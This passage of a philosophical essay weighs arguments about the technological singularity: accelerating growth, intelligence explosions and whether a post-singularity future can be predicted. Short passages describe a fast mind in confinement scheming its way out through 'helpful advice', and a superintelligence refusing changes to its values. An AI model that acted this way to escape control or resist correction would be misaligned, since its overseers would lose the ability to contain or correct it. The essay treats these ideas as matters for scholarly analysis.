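| Progress in the 21st century, in years at the pace of 2000 | about 20,000 | about 14,800 | about 20,500 |

The overstatement hardly affects his case, since a century of progress in 30 years would be nearly as startling as one in 25.

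Critics have made a bigger mistake in the other direction, by extending Kurzweil's figures further than he did. Kurzweil wrote that another twenty years' worth of progress would take 14 years and the twenty after that only seven, but he did not write that the halving would continue. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, continued it with 3.5 years, 1.75 years and so on. At the fifteenth step, about 27 years from the start, all the technological change of the twentieth century fits into eight hours, which Bess calls absurd.

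If the pace of progress doubles every ten years, successive portions of twenty years' progress take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years, and the fifteenth takes about eleven months. The second takes roughly half as long as the first, but after that the times shrink more and more slowly, and their sum has no limit. Bess turned this exponential into a hyperbola by extending two rounded numbers into an endless halving series, which adds up to 28 years and would make progress infinite in 2028.

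Kurzweil is partly responsible for such confusion, because he often says that the growth rate of information technology is itself growing exponentially. Such growth is faster than exponential but still finite at every date, like the growth that follows from Ord's formula A log A.

A more serious objection is that the acceleration may not be happening. Modis, a physicist who reviewed Kurzweil's book and whose list of historical milestones Kurzweil had used, calculated that the exponential pattern in such milestones implied more of them in 2025 than in the entire twentieth century. He remarked that they were already overdue, and 2025 did not bring them. The claim that the pace of progress doubles every ten years is much weaker, since it implies that 2025 would bring only about six years' worth of progress at the pace of 2000. It's also harder to refute, because there is no agreed way to count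 paradigm shifts.

### Why a smooth curve can have a special date

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee" of its curve, but an exponential has no knee. The technology writer Kevin Kelly based his criticism on this point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*. An exponential plotted up to the present day always looks nearly vertical at its right-hand end, so if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, he could have concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kelly therefore considers the singularity an illusion that seems near to observers at any time.

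In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that an exponential is smooth and looks the same everywhere, but said that infinity had never been the point. He compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the surface that hides what lies inside, not to the infinite density at its centre. He gave the early internet as an example. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, which looked identical on a logarithmic chart but had far greater consequences.

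This is a good answer, but it works only because it brings in a second quantity. Ten million nodes is a large number compared with the world's population, which grew very little in those ten years. Kurzweil's book has a clearer example, about a lake where the lily pads double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1% of the water, and a few weeks and seven doublings later they have covered all of it and killed the fish. The disaster has a date because the lake is a fixed size, not because of any special point in the pads' growth.

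How quickly the owner can clear the pads matters too. If they double every three days and he needs a week to clear them, he has to start by the time they cover a fifth of the lake, when most of the water still looks fine.

### The time people need to respond

For technology, the fixed quantity is how quickly people can respond. Kurzweil describes biological intelligence as "effectively of fixed capacity", and he thinks scientists' habit of looking only one step ahead was adequate when a generation of technology lasted longer than a human generation. Everyone who thinks fast but finite change is enough for a singularity relies on some version of the premise that people, laws and institutions need a roughly fixed time to respond to something new, however fast new things arrive.

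Society can cope with technological change only up to a certain pace. Suppose legislators and regulators need L years to understand a new technology and adapt to it. By the time they finish, they are behind by about L times the pace of change. If society can cope with being at most G units behind, it can cope with a pace of at most G/L units a year. With a delay of two years and a tolerance of ten units, the limit is five units a year. A pace that rises by the same amount every year will eventually pass any such limit.

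Change doesn't have to keep accelerating for the future to become unpredictable. The tenfold speed-up of AI research that Ord considers in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* would be enough. In 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote about technology in general speeding up by the same factor, so that a century of progress happens in a decade. At that pace, a law that takes four years to write would come into force after forty years' worth of development, about as much as there was between the first pocket calculators and the smartphone.

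Ord thinks that if AI accelerated its own development, it would outpace technical research on AI safety, deliberation inside the companies, and society's ability to understand and respond. He also worries that bigger jumps between successive models would take away the chance to learn from the harm done by AI systems of intermediate power.

Rapid change can make prediction harder because people forecast the effects of a new system partly from what earlier ones did. If it takes two years to study the effects of one system, and three more appear in that time, any forecast about the next one has to rest on evidence from a system four generations earlier. This can happen even when the growth curve is known perfectly. An engineer may know exactly how capable next year's systems will be and still have no idea how they will affect the labour market.

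However, the premise shows only that forecasts will come too late to act on. People who use it to argue that the outcomes are unknowable are claiming more than it supports.

### When change outruns adaptation

An invented example shows how much society's capacity to adapt matters. Suppose the pace of change starts at 1 unit a year and society can absorb 5. The pace then rises in one of three ways: by 0.1 units each year, by doubling every ten years, or along a hyperbola that reaches infinity in year 30. The table gives the year when each pace exceeds what society can absorb, first if that capacity is fixed and then if it grows.

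| Pace after t years | Capacity fixed at 5 | Capacity rises by 0.1 a year | Capacity doubles every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0.1t | 40 | never | never |
| 2^(t/10) | 23 | 30 | never |
| 30/(30 − t) | 24 | 26 | 29 |

If a society's capacity is fixed, linear acceleration is enough, because a pace that rises steadily for ever will eventually exceed that capacity, whatever numbers are chosen. The linear case crosses last, in year 40, when the pace is still only five times what it was at the start. The exponential crosses before the hyperbola because its pace is higher for most of the first two decades and a little beyond. That order depends on the numbers. For example, a steeper hyperbola, with a pace of 900/(30 − t)², crosses in year 17.

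If society's capacity to absorb change also doubles every ten years, the pace of change never catches up with it. A pace that starts at a fifth of capacity is still a fifth after a thousand years, though both have grown enormously. With a shorter doubling time, the pace would eventually overtake capacity, but that could take a long time. If it doubled every nine years, it would take about two centuries.

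Only super-exponential growth is certain to overtake a capacity that grows exponentially, but it doesn't have to reach infinity to do so. For example, a pace of 2^((t/10)²) is finite at every date. It starts at 1, reaches 2 after ten years and 16 after twenty, and exceeds the doubling capacity in year 21, eight years before the hyperbola does.

I. e., the growth curve alone cannot settle the dispute.

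Kurzweil's argument that exponential growth leads to a rupture works only if people's capacity to adapt stays roughly fixed or grows more slowly than technology. Those who hold the strict view can dismiss exponential growth only if society speeds up along with it.

The evidence on capacity is mixed. Kurzweil notes that a quarter of the population of advanced countries was using the World Wide Web within a decade of its invention, so people can take up a new product quickly. But working out its consequences is a different task. Children still take about two decades to grow up, and elections are no more frequent than they were a century ago. If a response needs even one slow step, such as a vote or a court appeal, that step limits the whole process, just as clinical trials limit a laboratory with infinitely fast thinkers. A roughly fixed limit therefore seems more plausible for law and politics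 than for consumer habits. Nobody has measured either capacity in units that can be compared with the pace of technology, so we have no real values to replace the 1 and the 5.

### Whose horizon?

If the future becomes unpredictable when change is too fast for an observer to follow, different observers will reach that point at different times, and some may never. Several people who discussed Vinge's ideas in 1998 thought this undermined the whole notion.

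Alexander Chislenko, one of those who answered Hanson's invitation, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon's location depends on the observer's position. He thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, because they had no working model of how technology and society shape each other. The future would look about as confusing to them as the present. But he thought large research organisations might come to predict technology and society better than anyone had before.

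Chislenko is right that the horizon is relative, but it still matters. The latest time to leave for a train depends on where a passenger lives, and a passenger who leaves too late still misses it. Whose horizon matters depends on the decision. For a new law, it is the horizon of legislators and voters, and a research group with an excellent model helps them only if it can explain its results in time.

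Damien Sullivan objected that the singularity looks bewildering only to people whose understanding hasn't changed along with the technology, such as hunter-gatherers who suddenly meet an industrial society. The people who build new technology keep revising their picture of the world, and he found it implausible that even they would be unable to follow what they were doing.

This argument is persuasive while people do the work, but it overlooks how little of that work each person can follow. If a field's output doubles every ten years and a researcher reads the same amount as before, the share she reads falls to a sixteenth of what it was in forty years. She and her colleagues all keep learning, but none of them has a view of the whole field. Sullivan also accepted that minds thinking a thousand times faster than ours might one day overwhelm us, and people could hardly keep up with such minds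 by staying alert.

Michael Lorrey went further in a mailing-list post titled *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*. He argued that the singularity will always be in the future because people's intelligence and imagination grow as they approach it. He wrote that internet culture was already beyond the horizon for some people alive in 1998, while those inside it simply thought of themselves as human and looked ahead to the next thing.

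For that to be reassuring, people's foresight has to grow at least as fast as the pace of change, as in the last column of the table. Lorrey assumes it will, without giving a reason. People can also be in danger even if the horizon recedes for ever. A driver in fog who can see 50 metres ahead never reaches the edge of what she can see, but she has only 3.6 seconds to react to anything that appears there at 50 km/h, and 1.8 seconds at 100 km/h. Lorrey himself expected that anyone too many software generations behind would become obsolete.

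In 2012, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter considered a society of minds running on computers that keep getting faster. Outside observers would see an explosion of speed, but the minds themselves would notice no acceleration, because everything in their simulated world would speed up with them.

In Ord's version of Solomonoff's example, the machines' speed becomes infinite after four calendar years. But the machines think twice as fast after each doubling, so every doubling takes two years of their own time. Measured in that time, their speed grows exponentially forever, without a singularity.

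The machines would still detect the change, because the physical world would seem to slow down. After four doublings, a chip factory that takes three calendar years to build would take 48 years on their clock. The people outside rely on laws, elections and emergency plans that run on calendar time, so they would have four years at most.

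## The case that smarter minds matter, not the growth curve

Solomonoff's machines think faster than people but don't have to think better. Good and Vinge hold that the course of history changes abruptly when something smarter than a human, not just faster, starts doing the inventing, whatever curve technology was following before.

### Good's argument

Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better successor. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and people would soon be far less intelligent than the machines. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent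 machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The first step is very hard to fault. Suppose engineers have just built the best machine they can, and it is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design a machine better than itself, unless no better machine is possible. Much of this follows from the definition, which includes being better than people at engineering. A machine that surpassed people at everything except engineering would not start an intelligence explosion.

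Whether anyone can build the first machine is a separate question, and Good was optimistic about it because of the costs he expected. Good (1962) suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, but a "baby Newton" or better would cost only a small percentage more than that. If he was right, engineers who reach the ordinary human level will pass the best human level soon afterwards.

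The later steps of the argument are looser. Good doesn't say how much better each machine will be than the last, or how long it will take to build. Suppose the first redesign adds 10% to a machine's intelligence, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. For machines to far surpass people, the gains have to add up to a large total, but it can be finite, and Good gives no growth law that would make it infinite.

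He thought all this would more likely than not happen in the twentieth century, but it didn't. He comes closest to a claim about prediction when he writes that the explosion will transform society "in an unimaginable way", a sentence included in organism.earth's collection of quotations from the paper. He attributes this to the machine's intelligence and doesn't mention a rate of change.

### Vinge's opaque wall

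In a 2008 interview that Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), Vinge recalled using the word "singularity" on a panel at a 1982 AI conference. Moravec, whom he met there, agreed with everything except the word. Moravec told him that people who took part in the transition would find it smooth, and that he intended "to ride that curve". In January 1983, Vinge published an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* presents the magazine page as the first use of the term in its modern technological sense.

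Vinge made the full argument in his 1993 paper, where he listed four ways to get superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he used that growth curve only to estimate the timing. If hardware levelled off too early, there would be no singularity, however powerful the machines had become by then.

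Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first. Those who tried to work out in detail what technology might do felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their unknowable worlds millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into the unknowable soon. A novelist can invent faster spaceships without being a better engineer, but it is much harder to invent the plans of a character cleverer than the novelist. The claim that the wall is opaque is disputed, and Vinge's critics in 1998 attacked it more than any other.

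Vinge expected such a change by analogy with the difference between animals and people. Animals can solve problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each new solution by whether the animals that use it survive. People can imagine an action and reject it before anyone gets hurt, which Vinge reckoned lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He thought a machine that could run such imaginary trials much faster again would take the world into a regime as different from the human past "as we humans are from the lower animals".

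The comparison with human evolution is only an analogy, and it rests on one past case, but it is useful here because no curve of biological progress had to approach infinity before people could appear. Evolution produced an animal with a new way of solving problems, and from then on the earlier pace of evolution was a poor guide to what would happen.

### Why a fast dog is not enough

Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs very fast "weakly superhuman", and he thought its speed alone would make it impossible to keep locked up. If you were confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, each of their weeks would give you about 19,000 years to think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

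But speed does not give a mind abilities it lacks. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of dog life, run at very high speed, would "add up to any human insight". He used "strong superhumanity" for minds that are better than ours in more than speed, and believed that our best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about such minds.

The philosopher David Chalmers gives more weight to speed. In *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to commentators on an earlier article, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks such a being would be many levels beyond us, if not as far as we are beyond mice, then at least as far as we are beyond dogs.

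Vinge's dog does not refute this. More time does not help a dog with mathematics because it has no language and little capacity for abstract thought. People have both, and with enough time they may be able to reach any scientific result, or some results may always be beyond them. Nobody knows which is true. Weak superhumanity would be enough to make human forecasts arrive too late to act on. Strong superhumanity is needed only for the claim that people could not understand the outcome.

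### Fast change as a side effect

The 1993 paper describes the growth in two inconsistent ways. Vinge expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", and then called the result "an exponential runaway". If each generation doubles the level of intelligence and takes less time than the one before, growth is faster than exponential, and it could even reach a mathematical singularity if the generations shortened fast enough. Vinge gives no figures, and he probably meant "exponential" in its everyday sense of very fast.

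In 1998 Vinge told his commentators that his version of the singularity did not imply that anything becomes infinite. He conceded that the word suggests otherwise and called this probably the word's greatest weakness. He had wanted to borrow from mathematics the idea of a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description is needed.

A model can fail in this way without any infinity. A formula for how water expands as it warms works well until the water boils. The formula gives ordinary values for both 100°C and 110°C, with no sign that the liquid will have turned to steam. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a particular date, so the curve itself shows when the model will fail. Under Vinge's definition, predicting when the model will fail requires knowing something about minds that is not in the growth curve.

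Bostrom had listed near-vertical progress as one of the things people mean by a singularity, and Vinge replied that for him it was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. In the 2008 interview he called smarter-than-human minds the "fundamental crux". Without them, he said, progress would probably never reach the point von Neumann had imagined, where it becomes too fast for people to understand. Vinge expects smart machines to produce the fast progress, the reverse of Kurzweil's view.

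Vinge sketched how progress might stall without smarter minds. His "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" says that the best possible software performance rises only with the logarithm of hardware performance. Each doubling of hardware performance then adds the same fixed amount to software performance, so a millionfold improvement in hardware adds only about twenty such amounts. He offered this as the explanation that analysts might give in 2050 if no singularity had happened, without claiming that it was true.

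His singularity has no fixed speed either. In a "hard take-off", the whole transition might take about a hundred hours. Most of his friends found this unbelievable, but he thought it imaginable, partly because the Slammer computer worm had spread to nearly every machine it could reach in about 20 minutes. The worm is weak evidence because it only had to copy itself, whereas in an intelligence explosion each copy must be better than the last. He hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer, and he still counted it as a singularity.

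The pace of growth still matters, however. Vinge said that if the transition took years, people might use the new technology to become smarter themselves, and his claim that they could not understand the outcome "may be a moot point". Whether people get left behind would then depend on whether machines improve faster than people can.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky separated these ideas in a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (MIRI, 2007). He described three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger one.

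| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the past understates how much change to expect | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when key technologies will arrive |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent than such minds can predict what they will do |
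| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, and the process surges to superintelligence |

The schools are logically distinct, since a superhuman mind that nobody could predict might still be unable to improve itself. Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people mix the schools together even though their strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the year 2099 contradicts the event-horizon school, which holds that such a future can't be foreseen. It also assumes that machines will improve at the old pace after they take over the work, which the intelligence-explosion school denies. The schools' core claims, however, support each other.

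Yudkowsky compared the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each fission causes more than one further fission on average. Such a reaction grows exponentially. With an average of 1.01 further fissions, it grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand generations. In a bomb this takes a tiny fraction of a second, because each generation is so short. If each generation took a year, the same growth would take a thousand years and nobody would call it an explosion. Yudkowsky expected self-improving machines to work at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, so his conclusion depends on a short generation time. It doesn't require growth to become infinite, and he expected the process to end at physical limits.

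### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers wanted an argument clear enough that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He published it in 2010 and restated it in the 2012 reply. "AI" means a machine at the human level, "AI+" one above that level, and "AI++" one as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
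2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Each step assumes that no catastrophe, shortage of resources, lack of interest or other obstacle prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the timetable is much slower than that of a hard take-off.

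Chalmers bases the first premise mainly on the prospect of simulating a brain in a computer. The second requires only a method of building AI that engineers can extend a little further. The third depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a designer's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

If proportionality holds, a machine 10% smarter than its designer can design one 10% smarter than itself. After n generations, intelligence is 1.1^n times its starting level, so it grows exponentially with the number of generations. Its growth in calendar time depends on how long each generation takes. The table assumes the first generation takes one year and shows how many years pass before intelligence reaches a given multiple of its starting level.

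| Length of each generation | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one year | 25 | 73 | 145 | never |
| Previous length divided by 1.1 | 9.98 | 10.99 | just under 11 | 11 |
| The same, but never below a month | 9.98 | 14.0 | 20.0 | never |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … of a year | 3.8 | 4.9 | 5.6 | never |

If each generation takes a year, growth is also exponential in time. If every machine also works faster in proportion to its intelligence, each generation takes 1/1.1 as long as the last, and the whole infinite series lasts 11 years. The level at the end of a generation is then 11/(11 − t), where t is the number of years since the start, so growth is hyperbolic. But if the generations last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the level passes a million in about half the time the hyperbolic case takes, although it never reaches infinity.

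Good's conclusion holds in every row of the table, because intelligence eventually passes any given level in each one. Chalmers's conclusion also holds, provided the generations are short enough to fit within the decades he allows. He recalls being fascinated in the 1990s by the idea that all of human history might converge to a single point, and a little disappointed when later discussions lost interest in it, but his own argument doesn't need it. If every generation gains at least a fixed amount, a finite number of generations will cover any finite gap, including one as large as the gap between people and mice.

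The AI researcher Drew McDermott challenged that minimum gain. He pointed out that if each increase is exponentially smaller than the last, the series approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already require every gain to be at least some fixed positive amount. This is correct, but as he acknowledges, it leaves open whether machines will keep making gains of that size. He says that he has no conclusive argument, and that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis.

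A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences in Berkeley suggested a good test of the argument. A superteacher is one who surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so by the same reasoning a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. People have trained teachers for thousands of years without one. Chalmers suspects that the parody fails because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because the pupils' brains set a limit. Machine designers can replace the "brain" too, which removes the second obstacle, but this does not show that a designer who is 10% better produces a machine that is 10% better at design.

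### When each improvement is harder than the last

Hanson had raised the main objection to runaway improvement in his 1998 comment on Vinge. An engineer starts with the easiest improvements, so later ones may take more work. He thought some people pictured a single engineer that keeps redesigning itself to be 1% smarter. If the task never got harder, each round would take less time than the last, and the engineer's intelligence would become infinite on a definite date.

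Suppose the first round takes a week. If the task stays equally hard, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in week 101. If the task gets 1% harder each round, the added difficulty exactly cancels the added intelligence, so every round takes a week, and by week 101 the engineer is 2.7 times as smart as at the start. If it gets 2% harder each round, the engineer is only twice as smart by then, and growth is almost linear. A difference of one or two percentage points in how fast the difficulty rises therefore determines whether the result is a singularity or steady progress, and nobody could work out which figure is right by thinking about engineers in general.

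Hanson therefore looked to past experience. Students learn how to learn, but schooling yields less and less after the most valuable lessons, so their ability does not grow without limit. Average IQ scores rose steadily through the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers made chip designers much more productive for decades, but their design problems also got harder, so Moore's law did not speed up.

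These examples show that better thinking doesn't have to cause a runaway, but the feedback was weak in all of them. Better schooling did not let students build better brains, and chip designers could not double their numbers each time chips improved. Hanson later argued that rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce vastly greater intelligence even without AI. Chalmers replied that three IQ points per decade add up to only 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but not AI++.

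Yudkowsky came to treat the whole issue as one of returns, meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He described these "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment" as an open problem.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the returns will be too low. He grants that machines may reach roughly human intelligence, and disputes only the assumption that they will then improve quickly for a long time. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He adds that clever new researchers would not change this, because easy discoveries are scarce no matter who looks for them.

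He also points to bottlenecks. If a program spends a tenth of its time on something that nobody can speed up, no improvement elsewhere can make it more than ten times faster. A bottleneck that only delayed each gain would act like the one-month minimum in the table, which rules out infinity but still allows a millionfold rise in 20 years. A bottleneck that also limited the size of each gain would restrict growth more.

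Computer chips are Thorstad's most relevant example, and his figures allow a rough test of how much diminishing returns matter. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort had to rise eighteenfold to keep hardware doubling every two years, which multiplies hardware by about three million over the period. If machines did the research, and three million times better hardware supplied exactly 18 times as much effective research, hardware would keep doubling every two years. If it supplied more, each doubling would take less time than the last, and growth would be hyperbolic if both trends continued indefinitely in a continuous model.

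An 18-fold increase in research effort looks easy to achieve. Three million times as much computing power could run three million times as many artificial researchers, and even if only one in 100,000 were useful, there would be 30 times as many useful researchers. But the historical effort included expensive equipment as well as people, and extra software cannot replace a laboratory. Thorstad's chip figures show that research gets harder, but not that it gets harder too quickly for an intelligence explosion.

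The same figures matter for his criticism of Bostrom, who in 2014 modelled the rate at which machine intelligence improves as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed per unit of improvement. Bostrom assumed that effort rises in proportion to intelligence and that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it. The rate of improvement is then proportional to the square of intelligence, and on Bostrom's numbers intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite in eighteen. Bostrom supported the assumption about recalcitrance by supposing that something like Moore's law would hold with constant effort.

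Thorstad rightly objects that the effort was not constant. He also concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, which seems wrong for hardware. The effort per doubling rose eighteenfold, but a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as much hardware as one in 1971. By Bostrom's definition, which counts effort per unit, recalcitrance fell by a factor of about 165,000. Correcting the effort figure lowers the exponent p in Bostrom's model from 2 to about 1.8, which is still hyperbolic.

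Thorstad's case therefore also depends on the claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware improves. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Murphy's Counterpoint has the same form.

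Part of that evidence comes from the scale, since the chess and Go results are Elo ratings, which make exponential progress look linear. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose other measures, but asks them to show that gains on those measures bring equal gains in the ability to design AI. That is a fair requirement, and the odds of winning at chess do not meet it.

In 2010, Chalmers argued that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to an enormous difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one case from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could avoid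 this second objection by speaking only of design ability rather than intelligence, but it is doubtful that Turing's computers had any design ability.

Thorstad concludes that such an extraordinary claim needs far better evidence than anyone has given, and he seems to be right about confident predictions of an explosion. The claim that smarter minds will come and will matter needs much less evidence. He calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same rise would take twenty years, which he considers too slow for many accounts of an explosion. But twenty years is well within the decades that Chalmers allows between AI+ and AI++, and doubling every two years is ordinary exponential growth.

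## The case that much stays predictable at any pace

Minds smarter than ours could arrive soon without making the future unknowable. Several people in the 1998 discussion that Hanson edited accepted the idea of superintelligence, and some also accepted very fast change, but they rejected the claim that nobody could know what would follow.

Bostrom thought people underrated how strong that claim is. It means that nobody can learn what the world will be like after the singularity, not just that we know little about it now. Anyone convinced of this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could tell whether an action today would make the result better or worse.

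This makes the claim hard to hold consistently, though it may still be true even if it is discouraging. Anyone who thinks some kinds of transition are safer than others is already predicting something about their outcomes. Vinge hoped for a slow transition because it would be safer, and he told Hanson that in a slow transition, speculating about what superhumans might be like is "a matter of life and death".

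### Predicting the destination from the values

Bostrom also suggested forecasting the future from the values of the people who create the first superintelligence. In his account, people will build it or become it, so they can influence what it values, and its technology will then let it reshape the world to fit those values. A forecaster can therefore ask which values the most influential people are likely to have when they build it, without having to predict the machine's plans. Bostrom expected the list of likely values to be fairly short. Each value has an *attractor*, the state of the world that maximizes that value. His "track hypothesis" is that once events start moving toward an attractor, they continue until they reach it.

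Someone who drops a marble into a bowl can't predict its path but knows where it will stop, whether it rolls fast or slowly. Similarly, the track hypothesis contains no growth curve, so its forecast is the same whether technology grows exponentially or hyperbolically.

Some predictions would hold on nearly every path technology could take. Bostrom was reasonably confident that a superintelligence would start colonizing space in all directions, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. A likely reason is that more matter and energy help with almost any goal that has no upper limit, such as creating as much pleasure as possible or, in Bostrom's example, as many park benches. A machine that could fully achieve its goal on one planet would have much less reason to leave.

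Even this prediction has alternatives. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, gave a moderate probability to the idea that our universe is inhospitable to superintelligences and easy for them to escape, in which case they would leave it to us. Nobody has seen a wave of colonization coming from another star, but this doesn't settle the matter. It could mean that superintelligences don't expand, or that none has arisen near enough for us to notice.

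The track hypothesis also requires the values to be known and to stay the same. Bostrom recognised that a superintelligence might end up with values its builders never intended, but he said this would take a serious mistake. He found a machine that wants only to turn the universe into park benches implausible only because it is hard to imagine why anyone would build one. But a mistake could produce such a machine without anyone wanting it. People might choose from a handful of values, but they could create far more by accident. Until engineers can reliably give a machine the values they choose, we cannot predict which track the world will take from the builders' values.

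Bostrom also believed that a superintelligence would keep its fundamental values. He thought that people who expect a clever machine to rebel and find a worthier goal were at most describing human psychology. Yudkowsky disagreed at the time, and gave a moderate probability to a superintelligence becoming certain that all goals have zero value and then ceasing to act. Bostrom's view seems better, because a machine that judges a change of values by its current values will usually expect the change to bring about less of what it wants, and so has a reason to refuse.

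A machine that wants to keep its values may still fail to pass them on. Suppose each machine designs its successor and has a 99% chance of giving it exactly the same values. After 100 generations, the chance that the original values survive is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A hundred generations take a century at one per year, but only about two years at one per week. The pace of progress therefore affects the track hypothesis, because faster progress means the values have to be passed on more times in a given period.

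Even a forecaster who knew the final values might know little else about the future. Bostrom admitted that working out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure might be very hard, and that people might be unable to imagine how life in such a world would feel.

### Why people are not goldfish

Vinge liked to compare Mark Twain with a goldfish, as in an interview in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. A time traveller could explain today's world to Twain but not to a goldfish, and Vinge expected people to be in the goldfish's position after the singularity.

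Hanson replied that this treats intelligence as a single ladder, on which no creature can understand one much higher up. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, not because we are too many rungs above them. Theories of language and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of ideas, and much more restricted ones. People are already general in this sense. We might need new concepts to understand a greater mind, but Hanson saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us.

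A post in the mailing-list thread *Re: The Singularity* argues that a person can follow the steps of any computation a machine can perform, so whatever happens will very likely be explainable to us, "unless we run out of memory".

We might also run out of time to follow every step. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. Someone checking one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to check three minutes of its work. Being able to follow every step in principle is little use without a much shorter explanation, which may not always exist. Hanson's claim that people could understand the general nature of another mind is stronger, because that doesn't require following all its steps.

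He added that groups already understand things that none of their members could understand alone. Perhaps no single engineer fully understands a Boeing 747, but the airline can still tell passengers when it will land.

In a set of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney argued that prediction doesn't require understanding. He considered the popular comparison between people facing a superintelligence and insects facing people. Insects probably understand nothing, but their instincts contain a working model of the world. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, some of whom would try to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have lived off people for thousands of years without knowing what people are thinking. Finney concluded that we might also predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour, even if we couldn't understand the thoughts behind it.

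The comparison is less comforting than he made it sound. Natural selection fitted the butterfly's instincts to large animals over many generations, while people would be meeting superintelligence for the first time. The instincts also cover only some dangers: fleeing from every approaching hand doesn't protect a butterfly from a farmer who ploughs up its meadow. People might likewise predict a good deal about a superintelligence but miss the one thing that mattered to them.

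### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky later gave a more exact account of what people can predict about a mind better than their own. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagined watching Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. To predict the next move, he can only look for the best one he can find, so his guess would be the same whoever was playing. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a belief about the outcome, that Kasparov will probably win.

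Anyone who could always predict Kasparov's moves could play as well as Kasparov by making those moves. A stronger player's exact moves must therefore be at least partly unpredictable to a weaker player. But the result becomes easier to predict as the gap in strength grows. A spectator who guesses each of a player's 40 moves correctly half the time will get the whole sequence right about once in a trillion games. If that player has a 400-point Elo lead, the spectator can pick the winner about 91% of the time, leaving draws aside. With an 800-point lead, the spectator will be right 99% of the time, though the moves may be even harder to guess.

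Arbital calls this state of knowledge *Vingean uncertainty*. People considering a sufficiently intelligent program become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win.

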